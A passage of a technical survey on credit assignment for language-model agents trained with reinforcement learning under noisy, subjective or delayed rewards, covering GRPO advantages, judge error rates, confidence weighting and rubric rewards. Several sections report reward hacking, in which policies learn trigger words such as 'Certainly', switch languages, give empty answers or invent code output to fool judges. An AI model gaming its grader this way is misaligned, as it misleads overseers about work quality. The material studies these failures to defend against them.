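# Credit assignment for language-model agents when the final reward is subjective, uncertain or delayed

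## Credit assignment, and what it needs from a final reward

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of an agent's many decisions deserve credit or blame for the outcome. Marvin Minsky described it in 1961, and *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) quotes his question about a successful run: "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" The problem arises when a chess program wins after sixty moves, or when a language model searches the web forty times, writes a report and receives a single grade.

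The problem matters most in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system attempts a task, gets a score, and becomes more or less likely to do the same again. Developers first used it on language models to fit them to human preferences. Later they used it to teach mathematics and programming, where an automatic check such as an answer key or a test suite can supply the score, which is then called a verifiable reward. Developers now use the same methods to train agents, which are models that act over many steps by browsing, running code or talking to a user. Much of what people want from agents can't be checked automatically. A story, a piece of research or a week of help from a personal assistant gets at best a soft reward, which is a judgement or prediction that may be noisy, biased, disputed or late.

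### From a score to an update

Researchers call the language model they are training the "policy" because it gives a probability to each possible next action. The smallest action is one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final output, including all tool calls and replies. An agent's rollout consists of turns, and each turn is one response from the model plus whatever the tool, web page or user returns. At the end, the rollout receives a single number called the terminal reward.

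Training should raise the average terminal reward, but a test suite or a reader offers no formula to differentiate. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the standard way round this, the policy gradient. Write $\theta$ for the model's weights, $\tau$ for a rollout and $R(\tau)$ for its reward. Changing the weights does not change what a given rollout is worth. It changes how probable that rollout is. The probability of a whole rollout is a product of the policy's probabilities for its own actions and the environment's probabilities for its replies. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and differentiating by $\theta$ removes the environment's terms, since the model's weights have no effect on how a web page responds to a click. What remains is

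$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $J$ is the average reward, $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $s_t$ is everything that preceded it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the policy gave to that action. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in which to move the weights if $a_t$ is to become more likely. The reward sets how far to move. Developers estimate the average by running the model a number of times.

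Raw rewards make this estimate very noisy. Suppose every draft of a story scores between 6 and 8 out of 10. Each draft then pushes its own words up, and the information about which draft was better lies in small differences between large pushes. The usual cure is to subtract a baseline, roughly the score one would have expected anyway. The difference is the advantage, and it takes the place of the reward in the sum:

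$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

A positive advantage makes an action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the action, because the action probabilities must sum to one and shifting every action's advantage by the same amount therefore has no effect on average.

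The subscript in $A_t$ means that each action can have its own advantage. Credit assignment is the practical problem of determining those separate values.

### One number for every token

An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets them from a critic, a second network that predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The critic is usually another large language model, so it needs a lot of extra memory. Zhang (2026) calls training an accurate critic at this scale "notoriously difficult" in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models.

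Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without the critic. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts from the same prompt, scores them all, and uses the group as its own baseline:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the terminal reward of rollout $i$, and the divisor is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Because the formula has no token index, every token in rollout $i$ gets the same advantage, whether it is part of the decisive idea or a comma. With agents, GRPO applies this shared advantage only to the text the model wrote, and leaves out text from tools and web pages (*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

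Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, sampled 16 answers to each question. If 4 of the 16 are right, every token in a right answer gets +1.73 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is right, its tokens get +3.87 and the others −0.26. The standard deviation is small when nearly all answers succeed or nearly all fail, so dividing by it gives such questions extra weight. Lambert describes this as a bias, and some researchers drop the division. But that gives less weight to a lone success on a hard question, which may be an example worth learning from.

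The division also removes the scale of the scores, which matters more once scores are opinions. If a judge gives 4 stories 7.1 out of 10 and the other 12 stories 7.0, the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58, the same as if 4 answers had been right and 12 wrong.

When all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero. This is common early in training. Fan and colleagues trained a small model on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household chores, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop, with eight rollouts per task. In the first iteration, all eight rollouts failed on 9 of 16 ALFWorld tasks and 14 of 16 WebShop tasks, so the outcomes of those groups carried no information about how to do the task.

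### Why an answer tolerates this and an agent does not

Uniform credit is crude, but it has worked very well on single answers. Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO, rewarding only a correct final answer and the required format, and its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. If a phrase appears equally often in right and wrong answers, training raises its probability about as much as it lowers it, and these changes cancel over enough samples. The changes that remain favor whatever separates right answers from wrong ones. Zhang argues that the signal stays above the noise because a single chain of reasoning contains few critical decisions relative to its length.

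Credit assignment is harder for agents because their rollouts have more turns and more tokens. By Zhang's figures, a reasoning rollout is one turn of about 500 tokens for easy mathematics and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition problems. An agent's rollout has 10 to more than 100 turns and routinely reaches 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In one reported set-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such an agent fails because of one wrong tool call at turn 3, GRPO applies the same penalty to that call and to the dozens of good actions after it.

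Zhang also estimates, from a scaling argument and not a measurement, that the variance of the gradient grows in proportion to $T$ when one baseline serves all $T$ actions. With 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is then about 100 times worse than with one turn. A hundredfold variance is a tenfold standard deviation, and averaging out that extra noise takes about 100 times as many rollouts. Agent rollouts are slow, because resetting a browser or a sandboxed computer can take seconds to minutes, while a mathematics problem needs only a new prompt.

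Some direct evidence also comes from experiments, cited by Zhang, with a training framework called RAGEN, in which agents trained with GRPO ended up calling the same tool repeatedly with the same parameters. In ALFWorld, Fan and colleagues found that GRPO's agents returned to places they had already visited far more often than they tried new ones. Agents trained with GiGPO, a variant with some step-level credit, also kept revisiting places, so uniform credit is probably not the whole explanation. Still, when Fan and colleagues added a separate score for each step to GRPO and left the rest of the training unchanged, success in familiar rooms rose from 66.3% to 90.0%. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and how far the gain carries over to large models is an open question.

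### Scores for work that no program can check

All of this takes the terminal reward as given. When no program can check the result, developers have two main substitutes.

A reward model learns from pairs of outputs that people have compared, and predicts which output people would prefer. In the usual form it gives each output a score $r$, and the predicted chance that people prefer output $i$ to output $j$ is $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because the prediction depends only on the difference between scores, adding 5 to every score changes nothing, and a score of 7 is meaningful only when compared with the score of another output for the same prompt. An LLM judge is a language model instructed to grade an output or pick the better of two. It needs no special training, although some developers train models for the purpose.

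A process reward is a reward for an intermediate step rather than the finished output. Zhang argues that models that produce process rewards are doing credit assignment, since scoring each step is a way of dividing up the final result. The match is inexact because, as Lambert points out, the labels behind such models tend to record whether a step is correct, which doesn't necessarily show whether the attempt is heading in the right direction.

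Guo and colleagues used rule-based final rewards for mathematics, code and logic. They rejected learned reward models for these tasks because they had seen reward hacking, in which the policy raised its score without improving the quality the score was meant to measure. For general requests, they had little choice but to use a learned reward. They trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses, using preferences from another language model that compared each pair four times with the order shuffled. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in score, which is a sensible way to reduce noise but also discards the near-ties, where one would expect readers to disagree most.

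The training schedule perhaps best shows how much Guo and colleagues trusted each kind of reward. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps on rule-based rewards. In the final stage for DeepSeek-R1, they used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because more steps with them risked reward hacking. They say a dependable reward model is hard to build for tasks such as writing, and they regard scaling up reinforcement learning on such tasks as an open challenge.

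### Subjective, uncertain, delayed

"Hard to build" covers at least three different troubles, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

A reward is subjective when people who fully understand the output still score it differently. "Is this story good?" has no single correct score for a judge to estimate. More raters give a better estimate of average opinion, but the average can hide strong disagreement. Suppose half the readers give one draft 9 and another draft 3, and the other half do the reverse. Both drafts average 6, so GRPO gets no training signal from comparing them, even though every reader strongly preferred one.

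A reward is uncertain when a correct score exists and the given score estimates it with error. For example, a judge grading a literature review may miss an invented citation. Grading several times and averaging the scores reduces random errors, but it doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers.

A reward is delayed without limit when the fact it depends on becomes known long after the update, or never. The typical case is whether a piece of advice helped. Reinforcement learning has always dealt with milder delays, such as a chess program's wait for the game to end. But it may take years to learn whether advice about changing careers helped, and the person may never report back. GRPO adds a further difficulty because it needs scores for several attempts at the same prompt, and nobody can follow sixteen different pieces of advice and report how each turned out.

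Subjectivity, uncertainty and delay affect different agents to different degrees. For an agent that writes stories, the reward is mainly subjective. Delay hardly matters, because a reader can finish a story in an hour. The reward becomes uncertain when a developer replaces readers with a reward model or a judge, because the score is then a fallible estimate of opinions that already differ.

A research assistant's reward is mostly uncertain and delayed. A program can check whether a cited paper exists, but a grade for the whole report is an estimate. Zhang gives the example of whether an experiment was informative, which may become clear only after other people have tried to build on it. The reward is also partly subjective because it depends on which questions deserve an answer, though it is likely less subjective than a reward for fiction.

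A personal assistant's final reward is subjective, uncertain and delayed. Satisfaction is the user's own opinion, and many users never state it, so the developer has to infer it from what they do next. A user can also be satisfied at first with advice that turns out badly months later.

### What current methods assume

Zhang finds that most credit-assignment methods assume a pass-or-fail or numerical reward at the end of the rollout. This assumption holds for mathematics, coding and web tasks with clear goals, but not for agents that work as personal assistants, creative writers or research assistants, whose reward is "uncertain, subjective, or delayed indefinitely". Zhang calls credit assignment under learned or soft rewards "largely unsolved" and suggests weighting credit by the reward model's confidence as one possible direction.

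That verdict is one researcher's reading of the field, but papers from August to November 2026 give little reason to revise it. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* covers only tasks that end in success or failure. *VICT* (2026) traces credit back from the program that checks the final result, and assigns none where that program supplies no reliable proof. Fan and colleagues use a general-purpose model to estimate whether each step made progress, with no answer key for the steps. But the log given to that model ends with a line stating whether the episode succeeded, and there is no agreed way to decide that for a short story.

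## How errors in the final score reach every step

GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same advantage, so an error in the final score reaches all of them. How much harm this does depends mainly on whether the policy can influence the error. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if, among rollouts of the same true quality, it is unrelated to the prompt and to what the policy wrote. It calls an error systematic if it depends on either, as when a judge accepts any answer that contains a certain word. Random errors tend to cancel over many rollouts, but systematic errors don't, and the policy can learn to produce whatever triggers them.

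### A judge that errs at a constant rate

Take a judge that passes or fails each rollout. It passes a bad rollout with probability $a$, the false-positive rate, and fails a good one with probability $b$, the false-negative rate. Let $p$ be the policy's true success rate on the prompt. Good rollouts are a share $p$ of the total and pass with probability $1-b$. Bad ones are a share $1-p$ and pass with probability $a$. The expected score is therefore

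$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score}] = (1-b)\,p + a\,(1-p) = a + (1-a-b)\,p.$$

The leading $a$ is the same for every rollout, so the group baseline removes it, leaving the true success rate multiplied by $1-a-b$. With $a=0.2$ and $b=0.1$, a ten-point rise in true success raises the average score by seven points. As long as $a+b$ is below 1, the average update points in the same direction as it would with a perfect judge, but is weaker. When $a+b$ equals 1, the verdicts carry no information, and above 1, training favours bad rollouts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the same straight-line relation for a single rollout.

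Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, write $J$ for $1-a-b$ and add GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The average advantage of a good rollout then exceeds that of a bad one by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the judge's verdicts. On a prompt where the policy succeeds half the time, a false-pass rate of 0.2 and a false-fail rate of 0.1 reduce this gap from 2.0 to 1.4. If the policy succeeds only 5% of the time, the same error rates reduce the gap from 4.6 to about 1.7, because false passes outnumber true ones by about four to one. Constant error rates therefore shrink the gap most on hard prompts, where successes are rare and most worth finding.

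### An update made of nothing but noise

Soft rewards are often grades, which can also vary between equally good rollouts. Suppose a judge scores four such rollouts 0.68, 0.71, 0.74 and 0.67. The mean is 0.70 and the population standard deviation is 0.027.

| Rollout | Score | Score minus mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | −0.02 | −0.73 |
| 2 | 0.71 | +0.01 | +0.37 |
| 3 | 0.74 | +0.04 | +1.46 |
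| 4 | 0.67 | −0.03 | −1.10 |

If two of four mathematics answers are right, the right ones get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The noise in this table produces an update as large as one from real successes and failures. If the rollouts are research reports of 100,000 tokens each, GRPO raises the probability of every token the model wrote in the third report, with a weight of 1.46, and lowers the probability of every token it wrote in the fourth, with a weight of 1.10, even though the scores differ only by noise.

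The division gives these advantages an average square of 1 whatever the group size, so larger groups don't shrink them. Larger groups do make the overall update less noisy, because the random pushes partly cancel. According to Rad and colleagues, the remaining fluctuation is proportional to $1/\sqrt{G}$ for a group of $G$ rollouts, so quadrupling the group from 4 rollouts to 16 halves it.

Repeated judging takes less compute than more rollouts, but it doesn't help the group in the table. Averaging four independent gradings would halve the noise in each score, but the division would then scale that noise back up to its original size. Repeated judging does help when the rollouts differ in quality. If true quality and judge noise both have a standard deviation of 0.03, averaging four gradings instead of using one raises the correlation between score and quality from 0.71 to 0.89.

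Those figures assume that errors in different gradings are independent, which they probably aren't. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a finding that the votes of nine leading judge models are worth only about two independent votes. If every pair of judges is equally correlated, the correlation between their errors is about 0.44.

Some developers drop the division by the standard deviation, as in a variant of GRPO called Dr. GRPO. The advantages in the example then stay at −0.02, 0.01, 0.04 and −0.03, and prompts with a wide spread of scores dominate the batch. Repeated judging now helps even when the rollouts are equally good, because halving the noise halves the update. But common optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient as a whole, so dropping the division mostly changes the balance between prompts. If a judge scores nearly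 every story between 0.65 and 0.75, this rescaling amplifies the noise again. Dropping the division also reduces the weight of real differences, since a good story and an excellent one may be only 0.03 apart on the judge's scale.

Pass-or-fail noise has a similar effect on groups that would otherwise give no signal. When all eight rollouts fail, as they did on most WebShop tasks at the start of the training run described earlier, GRPO makes no update. But a judge with a 10% false-positive rate has a 57% chance of passing at least one of the eight. If it passes exactly one, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65. Over many groups these errors cancel out, provided that which rollout passes is purely random.

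### Training with randomly flipped verdicts

Experimental results broadly match the formula on the direction of learning. Rad and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 10,239 Python problems, with eight rollouts per problem, and flipped the test results at chosen rates. They report the share of held-out problems solved on the first attempt, averaged over five runs. This share was about 12.8% before training.

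| False positives | False negatives | $J$ | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Rad and colleagues conclude from their theory that noise changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up, as long as $J$ is positive. Their experiment doesn't settle this, because the runs stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisy ones still behind. The theory also changes when training includes a KL penalty, which developers often add to keep the policy close to its starting point. Learning then stops where the reward and the penalty balance. A weaker signal moves that balance closer to the starting point, so more training would not let a noisy run catch up.

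The effect of errors also depends on whether they hit a whole group of rollouts together or each rollout separately. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short programming problems. In one condition they inverted the test results of a whole group at once, which exactly reverses the group's advantages. If this happens with probability $f$, the average advantages are $(1-2f)$ times the correct ones. With $f$ at 20%, the average score late in training was within one point of the 89.0% that clean training reached, although the uncertainty interval ran from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. In another condition they flipped each rollout's result separately, which scrambles the ranking inside the group. At a 10% flip rate, the best score was 86.4%, compared with 89.1% for whole-group flips and 90.0% for clean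 rewards. This difference is only suggestive because just two runs used separate flips.

Some errors in soft rewards cancel out when drafts for the same prompt are compared. A judge that misreads a writing brief may misgrade all the drafts in a similar way, and if it scores them all too low by the same amount, subtracting the baseline removes the error. But an error caused by one striking sentence in one draft changes the ranking.

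Tolerance to noise varies widely between models. Gupta and Joshi cite one study in which a Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after the experimenters flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. In the same study, a Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped. Another study found that random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The survey found no training studies of verifier error in long agent tasks, so applying these results to personal or research assistants is still an extrapolation.

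### Errors that the policy can learn to cause

The expected-score formula treats $a$ and $b$ as constants. If they depend on what the policy writes, differentiating the formula gives two more terms:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[\text{score}] = (1-a-b)\,\nabla p + (1-p)\,\nabla a - p\,\nabla b.$$

The $\nabla p$ term rewards getting better at the task. The $\nabla a$ term rewards making bad work pass more often, and the $\nabla b$ term rewards making the judge reject good work less often. If a policy succeeds 20% of the time and the judge's error rates are both 10%, raising true success by one point adds 0.8 points to the average score, and so does raising the false-positive rate by one point. A stock phrase that raises the false-positive rate is probably much easier to learn than the task. If the phrase also makes the work worse, the update can reduce quality even though $a+b$ is far below 1.

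Egashira and colleagues tested how checker errors affect training on sums of decimal numbers, where they could compute the true answer and introduce errors deliberately. Their two models started with about 20% of answers right and reached about 90% with an error-free checker. Random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. Systematic false negatives also mostly caused delay. When the checker rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while the OLMo model learned to repeat English words in a pattern that the language detector failed to identify as English.

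False positives were more harmful. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the true one, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every rollout then got the same reward, and learning stalled. In other runs, the checker passed any output that contained a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", compared with 85.6% for clean training. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% because the model began to write code-like text and then make up the output of that code.

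To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$. They collect the set $S_t$ of outputs that contain the trigger and average the advantages $A^*$ that a perfect judge would have given them:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i).$$

A common trigger with a negative value tends to cause collapse, because outputs that contain it are worse than average. A trigger with a positive value tends to cause a plateau. Rare triggers with negative values usually disappear before the policy can exploit them. The error rate before training predicts these outcomes poorly. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that the checker accepted by keeping only those on one side of the correct answer. The initial error rate fell, but the final results got worse.

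Real judges fail in similar ways. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 5 of 10 mathematics runs against a pass-or-fail language-model judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. When Plesner and colleagues replaced their unit tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 70.4% and then fell while the judge's score kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 87.1%. They ran each judge only once. Both judges passed more than 90% of the correct work, so a high pass rate for correct work does not by itself prevent this kind of failure. Rubric judges also make exploitable errors, which the next section covers.

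### When no amount of data helps

More generally, an agent can't repair a bad score through experience alone. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the true reward of each state of the world from the reward the agent observes there. A corruption function, which can differ from state to state, turns the true reward into the observed one. If nothing restricts the true rewards or the corruption, no agent can guarantee good results. Every policy's worst-case regret, meaning its largest possible shortfall from the best policy, is at least half that of the worst policy. For any world that fits the agent's observations, another with the true rewards reversed and different corruption produces exactly the same observations, so the agent can't tell the two apart by collecting more data.

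Even rare corruption can mislead an agent, because one that looks for the highest observed reward may go straight to a corrupted state. Gupta and Joshi note that a few such states can bring regret close to the worst case. It helps if the agent can learn about a state's reward from outside that state, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled reinforcement learning. If at most $q$ states give corrupted information and at least $2q+1$ different states provide information about each reward, the correct reports outnumber the corrupted ones and the agent can learn the true reward. One source that the agent knows to be reliable is also enough. Everitt and colleagues also study agents that choose at random among states above a reward threshold instead of seeking the maximum, which limits the damage when few of those states are corrupt.

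The usual LLM judge isn't decoupled in this sense, because the text it grades can contain the phrase that causes the error. For a research report, a judge that reads the cited papers would be closer to the ideal than one that reads only the agent's summary of them. A survey of the user some weeks after the advice would be closer still, if the user answered.

### Correcting for a known error rate

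A developer who knows $a$ and $b$ can invert the formula. Cai and colleagues' backward correction replaces the observed verdict $\tilde r$ with $(\tilde r - a)/(1-a-b)$, whose average is the true reward. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.1$, a pass becomes 1.14 and a fail −0.29. GRPO's normalisation would cancel this correction, which only shifts and rescales the scores, so Cai and colleagues use the corrected values in place of GRPO's advantages. Their forward correction needs only $b$. It weights each pass by $b$ and each fail by $b-1$, so that on average good rollouts contribute nothing and bad ones become less likely.

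To estimate $b$, they send a sample of rejected answers to a small second verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that, with real verifiers, such corrections gain 1.2 to 2.8 points over an ordinary rule-based reward. In another study, where the wrong answer labels matched the model's own typical mistakes, the forward correction failed even with the true error rates supplied. The method can't be used for a short story, because there are no correct verdicts against which to count the errors.

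### Weighting updates by the judge's confidence

Confidence weighting does without known error rates. The idea is to learn less from a verdict when the judge seems unsure of it. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback*, call their version COSE. One language model writes questions, checks that they are valid, answers them and judges the answers. At each token of a check or judgement, the model has a probability distribution $P_t$ over its vocabulary $V$. COSE turns the entropy $H$ of that distribution, a measure of how spread out it is, into a confidence

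$$c_t = 1 - \frac{H(P_t)}{\log |V|},$$

and averages this over the tokens of the text. The update for answer $a$ to question $q$ is then multiplied by

$$w(q,a) = \mathrm{clip}\big(v(q)\,c_V(q)\,c_J(q,a),\ 0.1,\ 1\big),$$

where $v$ is the question's quality score, $c_V$ is the confidence of the validity check and $c_J$ is the confidence of the judgement. The clip keeps every weight between 0.1 and 1, so COSE never ignores a rollout completely. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a correct answer with values of 0.78, 0.91 and 0.94 gets a weight of 0.67. A wrong answer that the judge half-accepted has values of 0.51, 0.62 and 0.31, and its weight falls to the minimum of 0.1.

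COSE uses PPO. With GRPO, the weight would have to come after the normalisation, because normalising the scores in a group cancels any factor they all share.

Wei and colleagues tested models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, average accuracy rose from 48.0% to 81.4% on mathematics and from 55.3% to 86.3% on general reasoning. Without the confidence weights in the update, it rose to 68.9% and 81.0%. The weights therefore added about 12 points in mathematics and 5 in general reasoning, and the rest of the system produced most of the improvement. Some results are surprising enough to need replication. For example, the smallest model's accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, rose from 30% to 82.7%, while three competing methods raised it to between 32% and 35%.

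Because of its denominator, the confidence formula can give a high score to an undecided judge. If a judge with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens is split evenly between "correct" and "incorrect", the entropy is that of a coin toss, yet $c_t$ is 0.94. An average confidence of 0.31, as in the example above, would require the judge to be as undecided at each token as if it were choosing among about 3,700 equally likely tokens. In practice, much of the method's effect may well come from the quality score $v$. Wei and colleagues found that five different confidence measures gave nearly the same results, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. A simpler measure for a pass-or-fail judge would be the probability it gives to each verdict.

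### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

Uncertainty can also show which comparisons need a closer look. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a fast reward model for most comparisons and send the uncertain ones to DeepSeek-R1, a slower model that reasons before it answers. Given a prompt and two responses, the reward model estimates how much better one is than the other. They trained it on 6,766 human comparisons, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

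The model also computes an uncertainty

$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^\top \Sigma\,\phi},$$

where $\phi$ is a list of numbers that describes the comparison, $\Sigma$ summarises which kinds of comparison the training data covered, and $\lambda$ is a scaling factor. The value is near 1 for familiar comparisons and grows for unfamiliar ones. It leaves out the doubt that arises when a familiar kind of comparison is simply close. Xu and colleagues reason that a stronger judge can help with unfamiliar material but can do little about a question on which people differ. For fiction that distinction matters a great deal, as a later section on readers' disagreement discusses.

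When $u$ exceeds a threshold, the strong judge's verdict of win, loss or tie replaces the reward model's estimate. The method treats a win or loss as nearly certain. Each response's advantage is the average of its estimated differences from the other responses in its group.

The table shows accuracy on two sets of comparisons with known answers, when the strong judge handled about 43% of the comparisons. The hard part of RM-Bench pairs a better answer in a plain style with a worse one in a more polished style.

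| Comparisons | Reward model only | Uncertain ones to judge | Random ones to judge | All to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.3% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench, all | 68.0% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 88.1% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 67.1% | 73.2% | 70.1% | 76.8% |
| RM-Bench, hard | 44.9% | 65.3% | 59.1% | 78.9% |

Choosing by uncertainty clearly beats choosing at random, but the benefit is smaller for chat, which is probably the category closest to a personal assistant's work. Even the strong judge reaches only 76.8% on chat, compared with 95.7% in mathematics.

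Sending uncertain comparisons to the judge had a modest effect on the trained policy. Xu and colleagues trained on about 20,000 prompts with four responses each. On Arena-Hard, a test in which a strong model compares answers to open-ended requests, the policy's win rate was 28.1% with the reward model alone. It rose to 29.8% when the judge handled the 18.3% of comparisons that the reward model was uncertain about, and to 28.5% when the judge handled a similar number chosen at random. Sending that many comparisons to the judge took about 21,000 calls. On a second test, of multi-turn conversation, the best run with random selection tied with the best run with selection by uncertainty.

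### Ensembles and disagreement

An ensemble uses the disagreement between several reward models to estimate how uncertain a score is. A common design scores each output as $\bar r - \lambda s$, where $\bar r$ is the models' average score, $s$ is the standard deviation of their scores and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. This lowers the reward for an output that one model scores high and the others score low. Designers hope that a trick that works on one model will fail on the others.

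Xu and colleagues point out that $s$ can mislead, since only the differences between a reward model's scores have meaning. Suppose model A gives two drafts 0 and 1, and model B gives them 1 and 0. The standard deviation is 0.5 for both drafts. Adding 5 to both of B's scores makes them 6 and 5, and the standard deviations become 3 and 2. The penalty then favours the draft that A scored higher, although the difference between each model's two scores is unchanged. Subtracting each model's average for the group before measuring disagreement would remove this error.

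Shared mistakes are harder to remove. If all the models overrate confident prose, $s$ is small and the penalty has little effect. Gupta and Joshi's figure of two effective votes from nine judges suggests that shared mistakes are common. In their study, more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges. Another study got better results by modeling the judges' shared biases, but neither study tested its methods in reinforcement learning.

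### Confident mistakes and unfamiliar work

All three remedies use the judge's uncertainty to detect errors, so they can miss errors the judge makes confidently. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own method and warn that repeated training on confident errors may reinforce them. Confidence weighting mostly reduces the influence of errors that vary between gradings, because these look like uncertainty, but such errors largely average out anyway. Errors that recur every time are more dangerous because the policy can learn to cause them, and they get a larger share of the update because they look like confidence.

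Xu and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how common confident errors are. On RM-Bench, the reward model handled the 56% of comparisons where it was most certain, and the rest went to a judge. Sending every comparison to the judge would have raised overall accuracy from 81.9% to 88.1%. So in at least 6% of all comparisons, or about one in nine of those the reward model handled, it was confident and wrong where the judge was right. The accuracy lost by not using the judge throughout was at least 13.6 points on the hard comparisons, but only 0.7 points on RewardBench. This suggests that uncertainty works well as a filter when polished style and good content go together, but training gives a policy an incentive to separate them.

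Down-weighting uncertain scores can also put original work at a disadvantage. Xu and colleagues' $u$ is high for responses unlike those in the training data, and original stories and unusual research ideas are likely to be among them. Suppose a conventional draft and an original one are equally good and get the same advantage, but their weights are 0.9 and 0.2. The conventional draft then gets 4.5 times as much weight in the update. This adds to an existing tendency in GRPO. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, when several kinds of correct answer exist, the kind that starts out most probable eventually displaces the others, even with a perfect judge.

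There is some evidence that judges are least reliable on difficult work. In a study by Wei and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier without an answer key rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% for the easiest. But difficult work isn't necessarily novel, and the study covered only questions with known answers. We don't yet know whether confidence weighting makes a policy less original. The concern is plausible enough that routing to a second judge seems the better default for creative and research work, since an unfamiliar rollout then gets a second opinion and keeps its full weight. Routing depends on having a second judge that understands the work better, and there may not be one for a really new idea.

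Catching confident errors requires checks that don't depend on the reward model's confidence. Random routing did worse in Xu and colleagues' comparison, but it samples verdicts that the reward model was sure about, so a developer could use a small random share as an audit. Repairing the judge also helps. In one study from Gupta and Joshi's survey, training a judge on the tokens that had fooled it cut false positives per run from an average of 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused. A new search still found tokens that fooled the repaired judges 9% to 31% of the time.

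Egashira and colleagues measured how often training needs a trusted check. When they used the true checker on one training step in ten, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse required the true checker on every second step, and even then the policy usually kept the trigger phrase while learning to do the task.

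## Scoring finished work with rubrics

A judge that gives a research report one overall grade has to decide what matters, how much each thing matters and how well the report did. A rubric separates these decisions. Someone writes a list of criteria for the task and gives each a weight, and the judge only marks which criteria the finished work meets. The judge then has fewer decisions to get wrong, but the policy can exploit the fixed list.

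### From a checklist to a reward

Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. Having experts write criteria is too expensive for most training sets, which need a separate rubric for each of thousands of prompts. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write the criteria using a reference answer to each question. The models labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a mistake to avoid).

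An LLM judge then reads the prompt, the response and the criteria. It sets $g_k = 1$ if the response meets criterion $k$ and $g_k = 0$ if it doesn't. With $w_k$ as the weight of the criterion, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward as

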